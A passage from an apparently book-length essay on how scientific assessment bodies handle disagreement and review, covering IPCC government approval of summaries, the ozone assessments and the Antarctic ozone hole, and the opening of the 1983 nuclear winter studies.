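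Oppenheimer and colleagues accepted that consensus had value, but thought it had mattered most while governments doubted that climate change was a serious problem. By 2007, they thought, governments had more need to know about the extreme possibilities. They suggested full assessments no more than once a decade, with short reports on particular dangers in between, perhaps from competing teams. Competing teams would make disagreement visible, though governments would again have to choose between experts if the teams' results differed widely.

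Expert elicitation is a less disruptive way to record disagreement. Each expert privately estimates a quantity, and the organisers publish the spread of answers. This would have suited the disagreement about ice sheets in 2007, and the IPCC drew partly on such a survey for its 2021 storyline of a sea-level rise of nearly 2 metres. A guess can look like a measurement once it appears in a chart, so the organisers need to publish the experts' reasons beside their numbers.

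An assessment can also state a consensus and print the dissent directly below it. The IPCC's 2007 report, for example, could have included a note under its sea-level table giving the number of authors who expected the ice sheets to add much more, how much more they expected, and why the others were not persuaded. A planner in Rotterdam could then have decided how much weight to give the minority, and later readers could have checked which side was right.

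## Government approval and acceptance

Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but delegates from the member states must approve the part that most people read, the Summary for Policymakers. The delegates go through each summary sentence by sentence and can insist on changes. Supporters of this process think it gives the summary an authority that scientists alone could not, while critics think it lets governments tone down evidence that embarrasses them.

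### Approval, adoption and acceptance

The IPCC's 2013 procedures define three levels of endorsement, which differ in how closely governments examine the text.

| Term | What it applies to | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Summaries for Policymakers | Discuss and agree on every line |
| Adoption | The longer part of a Synthesis Report, which draws the volumes together; overview chapters of reports on methods | Endorse the text section by section, in a Synthesis Report about a page at a time |
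| Acceptance | The full volumes | Agree that the volume is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without going through it line by line |

The working group responsible for a volume approves the volume's summary at a session open to all governments. The full panel then accepts the summary and can note substantial disagreements, but it can't change the wording. The volume carries a notice that governments accepted it but did not approve it in detail. The false date for the Himalayan glaciers, for example, was in text that governments had accepted but not approved.

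After acceptance, authors may make substantial changes to the chapters only to make them consistent with the summary, and they must list those changes for the panel. Wording that governments negotiated can therefore enter the chapters, even though the summary is supposed to follow them.

### A line-by-line session

An approval session lasts about a week, or two weeks if it takes place online. Governments have already commented on the drafts in writing, so the authors know which statements will cause trouble. According to De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, who observed the panel's plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022, authors sometimes soften such a statement in advance and sometimes leave it in and prepare to defend it. The discussion of each sentence or figure then follows a regular course:

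1. The chair opens the sentence for discussion, and any delegation may propose a change. If nobody does, the sentence stands.
2. The authors, who sit on the podium, explain the evidence. They can accept the change, reject it or suggest other wording.
3. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many are, the chair sets up a contact group in a separate room. Two delegates lead it, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and both are supposed to stay neutral. It can go on for days.
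4. The plenary considers the result. If a few countries still object, the summary or the minutes can record their disagreement. If many do, governments may agree to delete the passage.

In 1990, lobbyists for the oil and coal industries and for environmental groups also suggested wording from the floor. During the approval of the next report, a co-chair asked them to leave the discussion to governments.

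Delegates approve a sentence without voting, by staying silent when the chair asks for objections. Rules from 1991, quoted in the political scientist Hannah Hughes's chapter *The Politics of Approval*, require governments to use "all best endeavours to reach consensus". If they fail, they should explain their differing views and, on request, have them recorded. One country therefore cannot formally block a summary, but chairs go to great lengths to avoid a recorded split, and delegations dislike seeing their country named in the document.

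The authors' power also depends more on custom than on the rules. The 2013 procedures say only that the coordinating lead authors "should be consulted" to keep the summary consistent with the report. But De Pryck points out that the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without their consent, so they can usually refuse wording that the science does not support.

Authors have limited power to keep a statement in a report that governments must approve. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the IPCC's 2014 Synthesis Report, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates suddenly became more cooperative. The two sides reached agreement the next day, but authors can hardly threaten to resign over every sentence.

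Delegations also participate unequally, with a small group of countries doing most of the talking. In an IPCC survey that Hughes cites, six of the 19 respondents from developing countries and economies in transition said that their governments had not reviewed any part of the 2001 or 2007 reports. Without such a review, a delegate can make only general comments about a 30-page summary of more than 1,000 pages.

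Still, the approval session gives poorer countries some influence over a text written largely by scientists from richer ones. The United States, Germany and the United Kingdom supplied 34% of the authors who drafted the summaries for the fifth and sixth assessments. Approval therefore adds more to the report's legitimacy than expert review can, at least for the countries that can take part.

### What governments give up

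A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it later. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chairman, told a UN climate summit in 2009 that all the world's governments had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". A news agency report in Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026) also describes accepted findings as a factual basis that all governments recognise. No court enforces this acceptance, but a negotiator who questions an approved finding at the UN climate talks has to explain why his own colleagues approved it.

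This gives governments a reason to fight over the wording while they still can. They also know that the IPCC's work can affect negotiations. At the 2007 climate talks in Bali, negotiators discussed a proposal, from a box in the IPCC's latest mitigation volume, for sharing emissions cuts between developed and developing countries. They eventually rejected it, but it had shaped their discussions.

### The 2014 mitigation summary

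In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the next volume on mitigation, meaning ways to limit climate change. They were also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and one of the main open questions was which countries should cut their emissions most. The draft summary included figures showing emissions by country income group.

Governments had already argued about such groupings in their written comments. The IPCC removed most countries' names before publishing the comments, but Hughes sorted a selection into developed-country and developing-country positions. One comment on the developed side was that it was factually incorrect to say developed countries bore much of the causal responsibility for climate change, because developing countries had produced 48% of emissions between 1850 and 2010. Another was that the summary left out the growth of coal use in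 Asia. China objected that the draft concentrated on the years from 2000 to 2010 and ignored population. On the developing side, one comment was a request to delete a phrase about the rapid growth of developing countries' emissions.

These arguments are selective, but some are reasonable. Developing countries may have produced 48% of emissions, but they also have most of the world's people. An accurate chart can draw attention to China if it starts in 2000, or to Europe and North America if it starts in 1850. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who helped write the volume, later called the grouping of countries "perhaps the single most contentious issue".

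The delegates could not agree on a grouping and took the figures out. They also cut most of a passage on international cooperation, including material on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Robert Stavins, an economist who had coordinated the chapter on cooperation, wrote on his blog that a contact group had deleted almost 75% of the text, in some places because only one or two countries objected. He and other authors complained that the result was a summary by policymakers rather than for them, though he did not accuse the delegates of bad faith, since they were there to defend their countries' interests.

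The data on income groups stayed in the chapters and the Technical Summary, so governments did not suppress them. But ministers seldom read either, and the global totals left in the summary governments approved did not show whose emissions had grown. Governments could have printed two charts, one of recent emissions and one of cumulative emissions per person, which would have met most of the reasonable objections and given readers more information than printing neither.

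### Drafts compared with approved texts

The Berlin session was unusual. Katharine Mach, Patrick Freeman, Michael Mastrandrea and Christopher Field compared successive versions of IPCC summaries in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016) and found that government review and approval generally lengthened the text, by 17% to 53% in recent reports. Summaries shrank in a few cases where the subject was politically sensitive and governments failed to agree.

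The researchers also followed one summary through the whole process. The authors made most of their revisions before the plenary session, in response to written comments. These changes were mainly about clarity, rigour and explanation. In the session, delegates focused more on policy relevance, whether the examples were comprehensive, and the finer points of expert judgement.

This is good evidence that governments do not routinely cut summaries heavily, but weaker evidence that they leave the message intact. A text can grow by half and still become vaguer if much of the new material is caveats. Researchers whom De Pryck cites suspect that governments use vague terms and qualifications in this way. Field had also co-chaired the IPCC's working group on impacts, and Mach and Mastrandrea had worked on its staff, so they were assessing a process they had helped run.

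### Houghton's claim

John Houghton, who led the working group on physical science for the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, wrote in 2007 that no wording had been added to the summaries and no changes made "for political or ideological reasons". Social scientists who have studied the approval sessions dispute this. Some have documented how Saudi Arabia and the United States tried to make the panel's early reports emphasise the remaining uncertainties to delay action. Others argue that negotiation produces statements so general that no government can object to them.

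Houghton's experience may explain part of the disagreement. When his working group approved its summary in 1990, participants found the meeting collegial and judged the text by scientific criteria. That year's session on the synthesis of all three volumes nearly broke down. The American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, and the Soviet delegation wanted the text to highlight possible benefits for farming. According to one account Hughes quotes, the meeting finished a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other on the podium.

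Houghton's claim is also about motives, which are hard to establish. A delegate from an oil-exporting country can want a sentence changed for political reasons and still have a sound scientific argument against it. If the authors accept the argument, the summary improves whatever the delegate's motive was. The claim is fairly plausible if it means that governments did not insert statements the authors thought false, since the authors could refuse. But what happened in Berlin seven years later contradicts the claim if it means that politics never decided what a summary left out.

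### How the ozone panel settles its summary

The governments that are parties to the Montreal Protocol commission the ozone assessments and decide what the scientists should examine, but they don't approve the text. The Scientific Assessment Panel's co-chairs, authors and reviewers settle the executive summary themselves, and for the 2018 edition they spent a week doing so in Les Diablerets, Switzerland. The panel then sends the assessment to the parties through the treaty's secretariat, and the parties decide how to respond.

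Delegations therefore cannot delete a figure, and no government has endorsed the wording. The parties have still tightened the treaty's controls several times since 1990, so governments evidently can act on an assessment without approving it line by line.

The IPCC might not be able to copy this arrangement for all its volumes. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have a separate panel for technology and economics, so the scientists handle questions such as how much chlorine is in the stratosphere. Their work is therefore more like the IPCC's volume on physical science than the one that governments cut in Berlin. Scientists would probably find it harder to keep final control over a summary that compared countries' emissions or evaluated a treaty.

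### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The IPCC also sets the release dates of its reports by consensus. Governments usually agree on these in minutes, one of the panel's co-chairs, Robert Vautard, told Reuters for *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*. But they have been arguing over the dates for the seventh assessment since January 2024. In Istanbul that month, they agreed that the three volumes would appear in 2028 or 2029 and the synthesis by late 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029*. They left the detailed timetable for later and then failed to agree on it in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok.

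Much of the argument is about the global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at the UN climate summit in late 2028. When governments met in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026, a contact group drew up seven timetables and reduced them to four. Bomzan (2026) lists them in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
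|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The dispute is mainly over whether ministers at the summit will have the volumes on impacts and mitigation as well as the one on physical science. Those two volumes bear more directly on money and emission targets. Even the earliest of these timetables would miss the deadline for the stocktake's technical phase, which ends in June 2028.

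In addition to the case for wider participation by scientists, Saudi Arabia argued that a compressed schedule would make government reviews overlap and overload countries that have few staff. Russia called the third option ideal and saw little risk of losing authors or relying on outdated research. But developing countries are divided. The chair of the Least Developed Countries group, quoted in Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026), called delay a betrayal of vulnerable countries.

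Saudi Arabia, Russia and India all produce a great deal of fossil fuel, so there is some reason to suspect their motives. Kenya also wants more time but is not a major producer. Zambia proposed keeping the earlier dates, avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). This would answer much of the stated concern, and ought to appeal to a government that mainly wants wider participation.

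Long negotiations can also shut out the countries that consensus is meant to include. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*, the 2025 session in Hangzhou overran by more than 30 hours. Many delegations from small islands and the poorest countries had to leave, and the others made the final decisions without them. The Addis Ababa session also overran.

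The IPCC's chairman, Jim Skea, suspended that session without agreement on the timetable or the budget. He called it a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The online session, which ended on 4 December, settled the 2027 budget but left the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea presented this as an encouraging sign of the IPCC's resilience. Vautard called the IPCC's announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because work would continue only under very difficult conditions, Carbon Brief reports.

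Skea said in April that the volumes could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted later dates have already got much of what they wanted without persuading the others. *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), an opinion article published by Bianet and written by a long-time IPCC participant, accuses several governments of using the consensus rules to slow the process.

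When consensus fails on a procedural question, the IPCC's governing principles allow the panel to decide under the general regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which provide for votes. A vote on the timetable would end the deadlock, but it might also leave the losing governments less willing to stand by the summaries when they come to approve them. This is presumably one reason the panel keeps trying to agree.

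The Trump administration reportedly kept US officials and federal scientists away from the IPCC's Hangzhou session in February 2025, and the United States, which had been the panel's biggest funder, quit in January 2026. The withdrawal also makes the panel less able to include scientists and officials from developing countries, because the trust fund that pays for them to take part depends entirely on voluntary contributions.

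The legal meaning of quitting the IPCC is unclear. The panel's 2013 procedures define its members as countries that belong to the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, and Reuters still counted 195 of them in October 2026. American scientists can still become authors, because observer organisations can nominate them. But if American delegates stay away from the approval sessions, other countries will no longer be able to tell the US government that it agreed to the text.

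### Evidence and commitment

Government approval is sometimes good evidence that a finding is sound. Saudi Arabia exports oil, and its well-prepared delegates have a strong reason to look for faults in any statement that people are causing global warming. In 2021 they accepted a statement that called the human role unequivocal. They probably could not find an objection that the authors would have had to accept, and an unsound statement would have been less likely to survive their search.

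A government's approval of a sentence adds very little credibility if the government has no stake in it or no staff to examine it. The same authors also explain the evidence to all the delegates, so the 195 approvals are far from independent. Approval is evidence only for what is in the text, so an official who finds no mention of a danger in an approved summary should check the chapters before concluding that the authors thought it was minor.

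A government can also approve a finding without committing itself to anything. In October 2018 the United States joined in approving the summary of a special report on 1.5 degrees of warming, but had the minutes state that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. At the UN climate talks two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text "welcoming" the report because they feared others would use it to call for stronger action.

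The American statement was close to the IPCC's own definition of approval, though it looks like an attempt to hold two conflicting positions. Under the 2013 procedures, a working group's approval means that the summary is consistent with the factual material in the full report. It doesn't oblige a government to believe the report or to cut emissions.

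## Comparing predictions with measurements: the ozone assessments

Reviewers and governments examine an assessment before it comes out, and scientists can check its predictions against measurements for decades afterwards. They have checked predictions about the ozone layer this way since the 1970s, but no assessment had predicted the most severe ozone loss they found.

### The 1974 hypothesis

Manufacturers liked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because they are stable, don't burn and aren't poisonous. Molina and Rowland worked out what eventually happens to such a stable gas:

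1. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with much near the ground, so they build up and slowly mix into the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the ozone.
2. High in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off the CFC molecules.
3. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

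The chlorine atom comes out of the last step unchanged and can react with more ozone. It may destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it, so a small amount of chlorine can do a lot of damage.

Within a few years, researchers had found both CFCs and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. But they could not yet detect any loss of ozone, because ozone levels naturally varied by more than the loss the models predicted by then.

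### Shifting estimates

Governments had to rely on models. The US National Academy of Sciences and its research council repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued at about their current rate.

| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, with a range of 2–20% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

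The estimates changed mainly because chemists kept remeasuring the speed of the reactions involved. A laboratory result in 1977 made CFCs look much more destructive, and later results made them look less so. These were honest corrections, but an official who had watched the figure double and then fall by three-quarters could reasonably wonder whether the next report would change it again. Britain's own assessments, published in 1976 and 1979, put more weight on the models' faults.

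Edward Parson, who drew on interviews and archives for his book *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), argues that the assessments of this period had little effect on policy because there were several, and each side could cite whichever suited it. In his view this changed with the international assessment of 1985, which involved about 150 scientists, including most of the leading researchers. Governments that disliked its findings could not easily assemble another group of the same standing.

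If Parson is right, the 1985 assessment was influential because so many of the field's experts had signed up to a single text. Its influence can hardly have come from a more alarming number, since it estimated an eventual loss of roughly 5% to 9%, depending on the model, which was close to the American estimate of 1982. It also wasn't the first international report. WMO and UNEP, the two UN bodies that sponsor the assessments, begin their own list with one from 1981.

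The claim is hard to test because so much else happened at about the same time. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole became public in 1985, and American CFC producers accepted the idea of international limits in 1986. The earlier assessments also had some effect. The United States, Canada and Sweden banned most CFC aerosols in the late 1970s. However, a 2011 summary of Parson's 1993 chapter *Protecting the Ozone Layer* explains that American regulators saw spray cans as a frivolous use that people could do without. The assessments may have been enough to justify cheap measures but not expensive ones.

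### The hole that nobody predicted

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay since the 1950s. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that ozone overhead in October, during the Antarctic spring, had fallen by more than a third, mostly within about ten years. The models had predicted losses of a few per cent over many decades.

The loss was so large that Farman's team at first suspected their instrument. A NASA satellite passed over the same region, but its software flagged very low readings as probable errors, and a faulty record from the South Pole seemed to confirm that ozone there was normal. When NASA's scientists looked at the satellite data again, they saw the size of the hole. Pawan Bhartia presented the image at a meeting later that year, according to Sharmila Kuthunur at History.com.

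The 1985 assessment noted the Antarctic finding and said it needed further analysis. The models all left out the same reactions, and the people best qualified to review the assessment were using those models, so more reviewers would not have helped to predict the ozone loss.

By 1986 scientists had three main explanations for the hole, and each implied something different about the air inside it.

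| Explanation | What instruments should find in the hole |
|---|---|
| The active sun had produced nitrogen oxides, which destroyed ozone | High levels of nitrogen oxides |
| Rising air had brought ozone-poor air up from below | High levels of gases from the lower atmosphere |
| Chlorine from CFCs had destroyed ozone with the help of ice clouds | High levels of chlorine monoxide, low levels of nitrogen oxides |

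Susan Solomon led an expedition to McMurdo Station in 1986 that found unusually high levels of reactive chlorine and low levels of nitrogen dioxide. These results favoured the chlorine explanation. In 1987 NASA flew research aircraft from Punta Arenas in Chile into the hole. In late August, chlorine monoxide rose steeply as the plane crossed the edge of the polar air, but ozone had barely changed. By mid-September, ozone fell almost exactly where chlorine monoxide rose. The chlorine was there before the ozone disappeared, which is consistent with chlorine causing the loss.

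The missing reactions take place on the surfaces of cloud particles, which form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter. They convert harmless chlorine compounds into ones that sunlight splits in spring. The models had mostly treated the stratosphere as a mixture of gases and ignored such surfaces. Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs destroy ozone, but their 1974 mechanism does not explain the hole.

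Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before the scientists in Chile had published their results. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks had relied on global models, not on evidence from Antarctica. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), he still described the chemicals he had set out to regulate as "suspected" of depleting ozone. Adrian Tuck, who worked on the flights, told Red Flag that careful measurement made it fairly easy to answer people who denied the science for ideological reasons. His point applies better to the years after 1987 than to the negotiations.

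### The Ozone Trends Panel

The hole covered one region in one season, but two pieces of evidence suggested that ozone was also declining elsewhere. Data from a NASA satellite appeared to show a rapid loss worldwide, and Rowland and his student Neil Harris had found winter losses in records from northern ground stations. *Neil Harris*, an interview with the American Institute of Physics, covers this work and his part in what followed.

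NASA and other agencies set up the Ozone Trends Panel to find out whether either decline was real. The panel involved more than 100 scientists. It reviewed published papers and, unusually for an assessment, also reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite data.

The satellite measured ozone by comparing sunlight scattered from the atmosphere with sunlight reflected off an onboard plate. The plate had darkened in space, which looked like a loss of ozone. The panel corrected for this by comparing the satellite's readings with ground readings taken at the same time and place. The ground records also had faults, such as sudden jumps when a station recalibrated its instrument. Comparing them with other data, including the satellite's, helped to find these faults.

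In March 1988 the panel announced that the northern hemisphere had lost ozone, even after allowing for natural causes such as the solar cycle. Between 30 and 64 degrees north, the loss from 1969 to 1986 was 1.7% to 3% over the year and up to 6% in winter. The winter losses were larger than the models predicted. But in the same reanalysis the panel found that most of the steep decline in the original satellite data came from the darkening plate, which makes it hard to argue that the panel was simply looking for bad news.

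Rowland and Harris belonged to the panel that upheld their result, though, and the panel used many of the same station records. Scientists meeting in the Netherlands that October confirmed the findings, according to NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had promised in the 1970s to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were a danger to health. In February 1988 three US senators asked it to stop. Its chairman refused in early March. Three weeks later, and days after the panel's announcement, the company said it would stop production as substitutes became available.

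The timing suggests that the measurements changed DuPont's position, and nothing else obviously explains such a quick change. There were probably other reasons too. The Montreal Protocol had already committed governments to halving CFC production, and a company developing substitutes would gain once CFCs were off the market. The announcement was still a considerable concession from a firm that had questioned the hypothesis for more than a decade.

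### The panels under the Montreal Protocol

Besides the Scientific Assessment Panel, two standing panels advise the parties to the protocol. One covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the other, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, covers substitutes and their costs.

The scientific panel's reports go through outside review much as the IPCC's do. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), 124 scientists reviewed the second drafts of the 1998 edition by mail. The authors then answered the comments in front of 73 participants at a week-long meeting. Each new team also has to compare its predecessors' projections with the latest data.

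The technology panel includes engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals under discussion. It works through specialised committees, and for a July 2026 meeting it gave delegates estimates of the funding developing countries would need and advice on subjects such as fire suppressants in aircraft, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

The case for including industry is that its engineers know things nobody else does. If an electronics company says it can't clean circuit boards without CFCs, an engineer from a rival that has already switched to water can dispute this more easily than a civil servant can. Electronics firms found alternatives to CFCs in the late 1980s, including some that removed the need for cleaning. Parson gives the technology assessments much of the credit for later rounds of tighter controls, because they kept showing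 governments that deeper cuts were feasible.

The objection is that the engineers' employers stand to gain or lose from the advice. A company that sells one substitute has a reason to find fault with another, and a company that still uses a restricted chemical has a reason to exaggerate how hard it is to replace. Rivals can't correct an error that benefits the whole industry. For example, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) suited chemical companies as replacements for CFCs. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed to cut them too.

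Members have to disclose their interests, which helps outsiders judge the advice but doesn't remove the bias. Industry's testimony is most useful when somebody can test the product. It deserves more suspicion on questions such as whether a use is essential enough to exempt. In November 2025 the parties again postponed decisions on how the panel should be organised (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

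### CFC-11

The parties had agreed to end production of CFC-11, a gas used mostly in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the amount in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012.

Scientists could infer emissions of CFC-11 from its measured concentration because they knew roughly how fast the gas breaks down. A molecule lasts about 50 years on average, so with no emissions the total would shrink by about 2% a year. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators slow the decline, but those leaks should dwindle as the equipment disappears. Changes in the winds that carry CFC-11 up to the stratosphere could explain at most part of the observed slowdown in the decline, so somebody was probably making the gas again, although governments had reported almost no production.

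Stations in South Korea and Japan then detected pulses of CFC-11 when the wind came from eastern China. In 2019 researchers traced about 40% to 60% of the global increase to that region. Emissions later fell to about their pre-2012 level, and the Scientific Assessment Panel concluded that the episode was unlikely to significantly affect the ozone layer's recovery, according to Le Canadian's *Cooling Paradox Must Be Addressed*. One uncertainty is how much of the illegal gas is still inside new foam. South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track* quoted Montzka as saying that a large amount could delay recovery by a few more years.

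The countries' own production reports would not have revealed this, because the gas wasn't in them. But the monitoring stations found the Chinese emissions partly because they happened to be downwind, and much of the increase remained without a known source. In 2021, the scientific panel told governments that the global monitoring network had significant gaps. A similar discrepancy has since appeared for HFC-23, an industrial by-product. In November 2026, KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* described concerns that reported emissions did not match estimates from atmospheric measurements.

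### When the ozone layer will recover

The 2022 assessment projected that, if governments kept their policies in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level in about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over the rest of the world, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

The protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, or raw materials for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that governments allowed this because they assumed only 0.5% of the material would escape. That assumption now looks wrong, as the study's estimate is about 3.6%. Reported feedstock use also rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates,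 these emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073.

The study's recovery date of 2073 is not directly comparable with the assessment's 2040. Without the seven-year delay, the date would still be 2066, so the study must define recovery differently. The delay is more useful than the date. The parties had already postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025.

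Year-to-year changes in the size of the Antarctic hole are a poor guide to recovery. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around the continent. Ozone levels inside it were still higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals present in 2000, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). His estimate comes from a model, so it is weaker evidence than the measured decline in the chemicals, which have fallen by about a third in the Antarctic stratosphere relative to levels before the hole.

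NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) provides a 55-page executive summary of the next assessment and gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the full report. According to NOAA's timetable, outside experts reviewed the second drafts in the spring, and all cited papers had to be accepted for publication by 1 June.

### What measurement adds to review

Unlike reviewers who used the same models as the papers they reviewed, the instrument at Halley Bay did not depend on any theory of chlorine chemistry, so it could show that the whole field had been wrong. Later measurements contradicted the modellers, a NASA satellite record, DuPont and governments' production figures.

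A good record of this kind is the closest an assessment body can come to that of Goldman's astronomer, who predicts eclipses. But the ozone scientists could not test their original predictions, because those assumed that emissions would continue, and governments cut them. They could test only what remained observable, such as whether chlorine was where the theory required it and whether ozone stopped declining once chlorine stopped rising. When a warning leads people to prevent a catastrophe, its record will usually include good evidence for the mechanism but none for the final disaster.

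Measurements can also come late. The ozone hole had already opened by the time Farman's team published, and CFCs last so long that it will keep opening every spring for decades. If a danger gave no measurable sign before it became irreversible, an assessment body would have only its models and reviewers to support a warning.

The British scientists could recognise the loss because their predecessors had been recording ozone for nearly 30 years, starting long before anyone suspected CFCs. The WMO now warns that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing as the monitoring network shrinks, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). With fewer measurements, the scientific panel can become less able to detect its errors even if its review procedure stays the same.

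## Repeating the work independently: the nuclear winter studies

The ozone scientists could fly an aircraft into the hole and measure the chlorine, but nobody can check nuclear winter that way without a nuclear war. Since the 1980s, scientists have only been able to redo the calculations with other models and assumptions, and test parts of the theory on fires and volcanic eruptions. They still disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to affect the climate.

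### From burning cities to failed harvests

The theory has five steps:

1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the smoke contains soot, or black carbon.
2. Heat carries the smoke upwards. Rain removes most smoke from the lower atmosphere within about a week, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years.
3. Soot absorbs sunlight. The ground below gets darker, while the smoky air warms up and rises even higher, a process called self-lofting.
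4. The land cools within days or weeks, the oceans cool more slowly, and rainfall declines.
5. Crops fail, including in countries that took no part in the war, and food trade may break down.

According to the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the most uncertain steps in the causal chain are the fires and their emissions, and the effects on ecosystems and society. Scientists can simulate the climate relatively well, but they know much less about how a modern city burns or what hungry people and their governments would do. The uncertainty also accumulates from one step to the next.

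The amount of soot depends on several quantities that researchers have to multiply together:

Soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel that burns × soot per kilogram of fuel burned × share of soot that reaches the stratosphere

Suppose the true value of each of these five could be anything from half to twice the best estimate. The result could then be anywhere from 1/32 to 32 times the central estimate. The extremes are improbable because errors in different directions usually cancel to some extent. But a team that leans slightly towards high values at every step will get a very different answer from one that leans towards low values.

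### The 1983 calculation

Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan became known by their initials as TTAPS. They had studied volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and Martian dust storms, according to Physics Today in 1985, and they applied the same methods to the smoke from burning cities. Their baseline was a war of 5,000 megatons, less than half of the combined American and Soviet arsenals. They estimated how much smoke and dust the war would produce, how high the smoke and dust would rise and how much light they would block. They then assumed that the smoke and dust spread instantly and evenly over the northern hemisphere.

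Their one-dimensional climate model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air and calculated the temperature at each height. It had no seasons and no winds to carry smoke from place to place, and it treated land and ocean separately. But it ran quickly, so the team could simulate many different war scenarios.

*Nuclear winter* reports in its abstract that in many scenarios of several thousand megatons, sunlight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 degrees Celsius. The abstract also calls the results "necessarily imprecise". These temperatures are for land that gets no warmth from the sea. With a rough allowance for the oceans, the team expected land to cool by 10 to 25 degrees on average and by 30 to 35 degrees deep inside the continents.

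*Nuclear winter* (Turco et al., 1983) also found that a war of only 100 megatons could severely affect the climate if the bombs fell on cities. This was the most startling result for military planners, because 100 megatons was less than 1% of the two arsenals. It was also among the least certain, because it depended almost entirely on how much smoke the cities would produce.

### Review before publicity

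Three of the five authors worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director feared antagonising the Reagan administration. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, Pollack asked Sagan to intervene, and Sagan persuaded the director to drop his objections.

The team circulated a draft in the spring of 1983. In late April, about 100 scientists discussed it at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Physical scientists examined the calculations first, and biologists then considered what the predicted climate would do to plants and animals.

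Sagan described the results to the public on 30 October in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, nearly eight weeks before *Science* published the paper on 23 December. A two-day conference in Washington began the day after the *Parade* article. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* reported that some 600 scientists and environmentalists attended and that four Soviet scientists took part by satellite from Moscow.

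Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) criticizes this sequence. Elizabeth Anderson also distrusts researchers who go to the press first, but the team did fairly well by that test, because many experts had seen the work six months before *Parade* readers did. The meeting gave critics a chance to find mistakes while the team could still correct them quietly.

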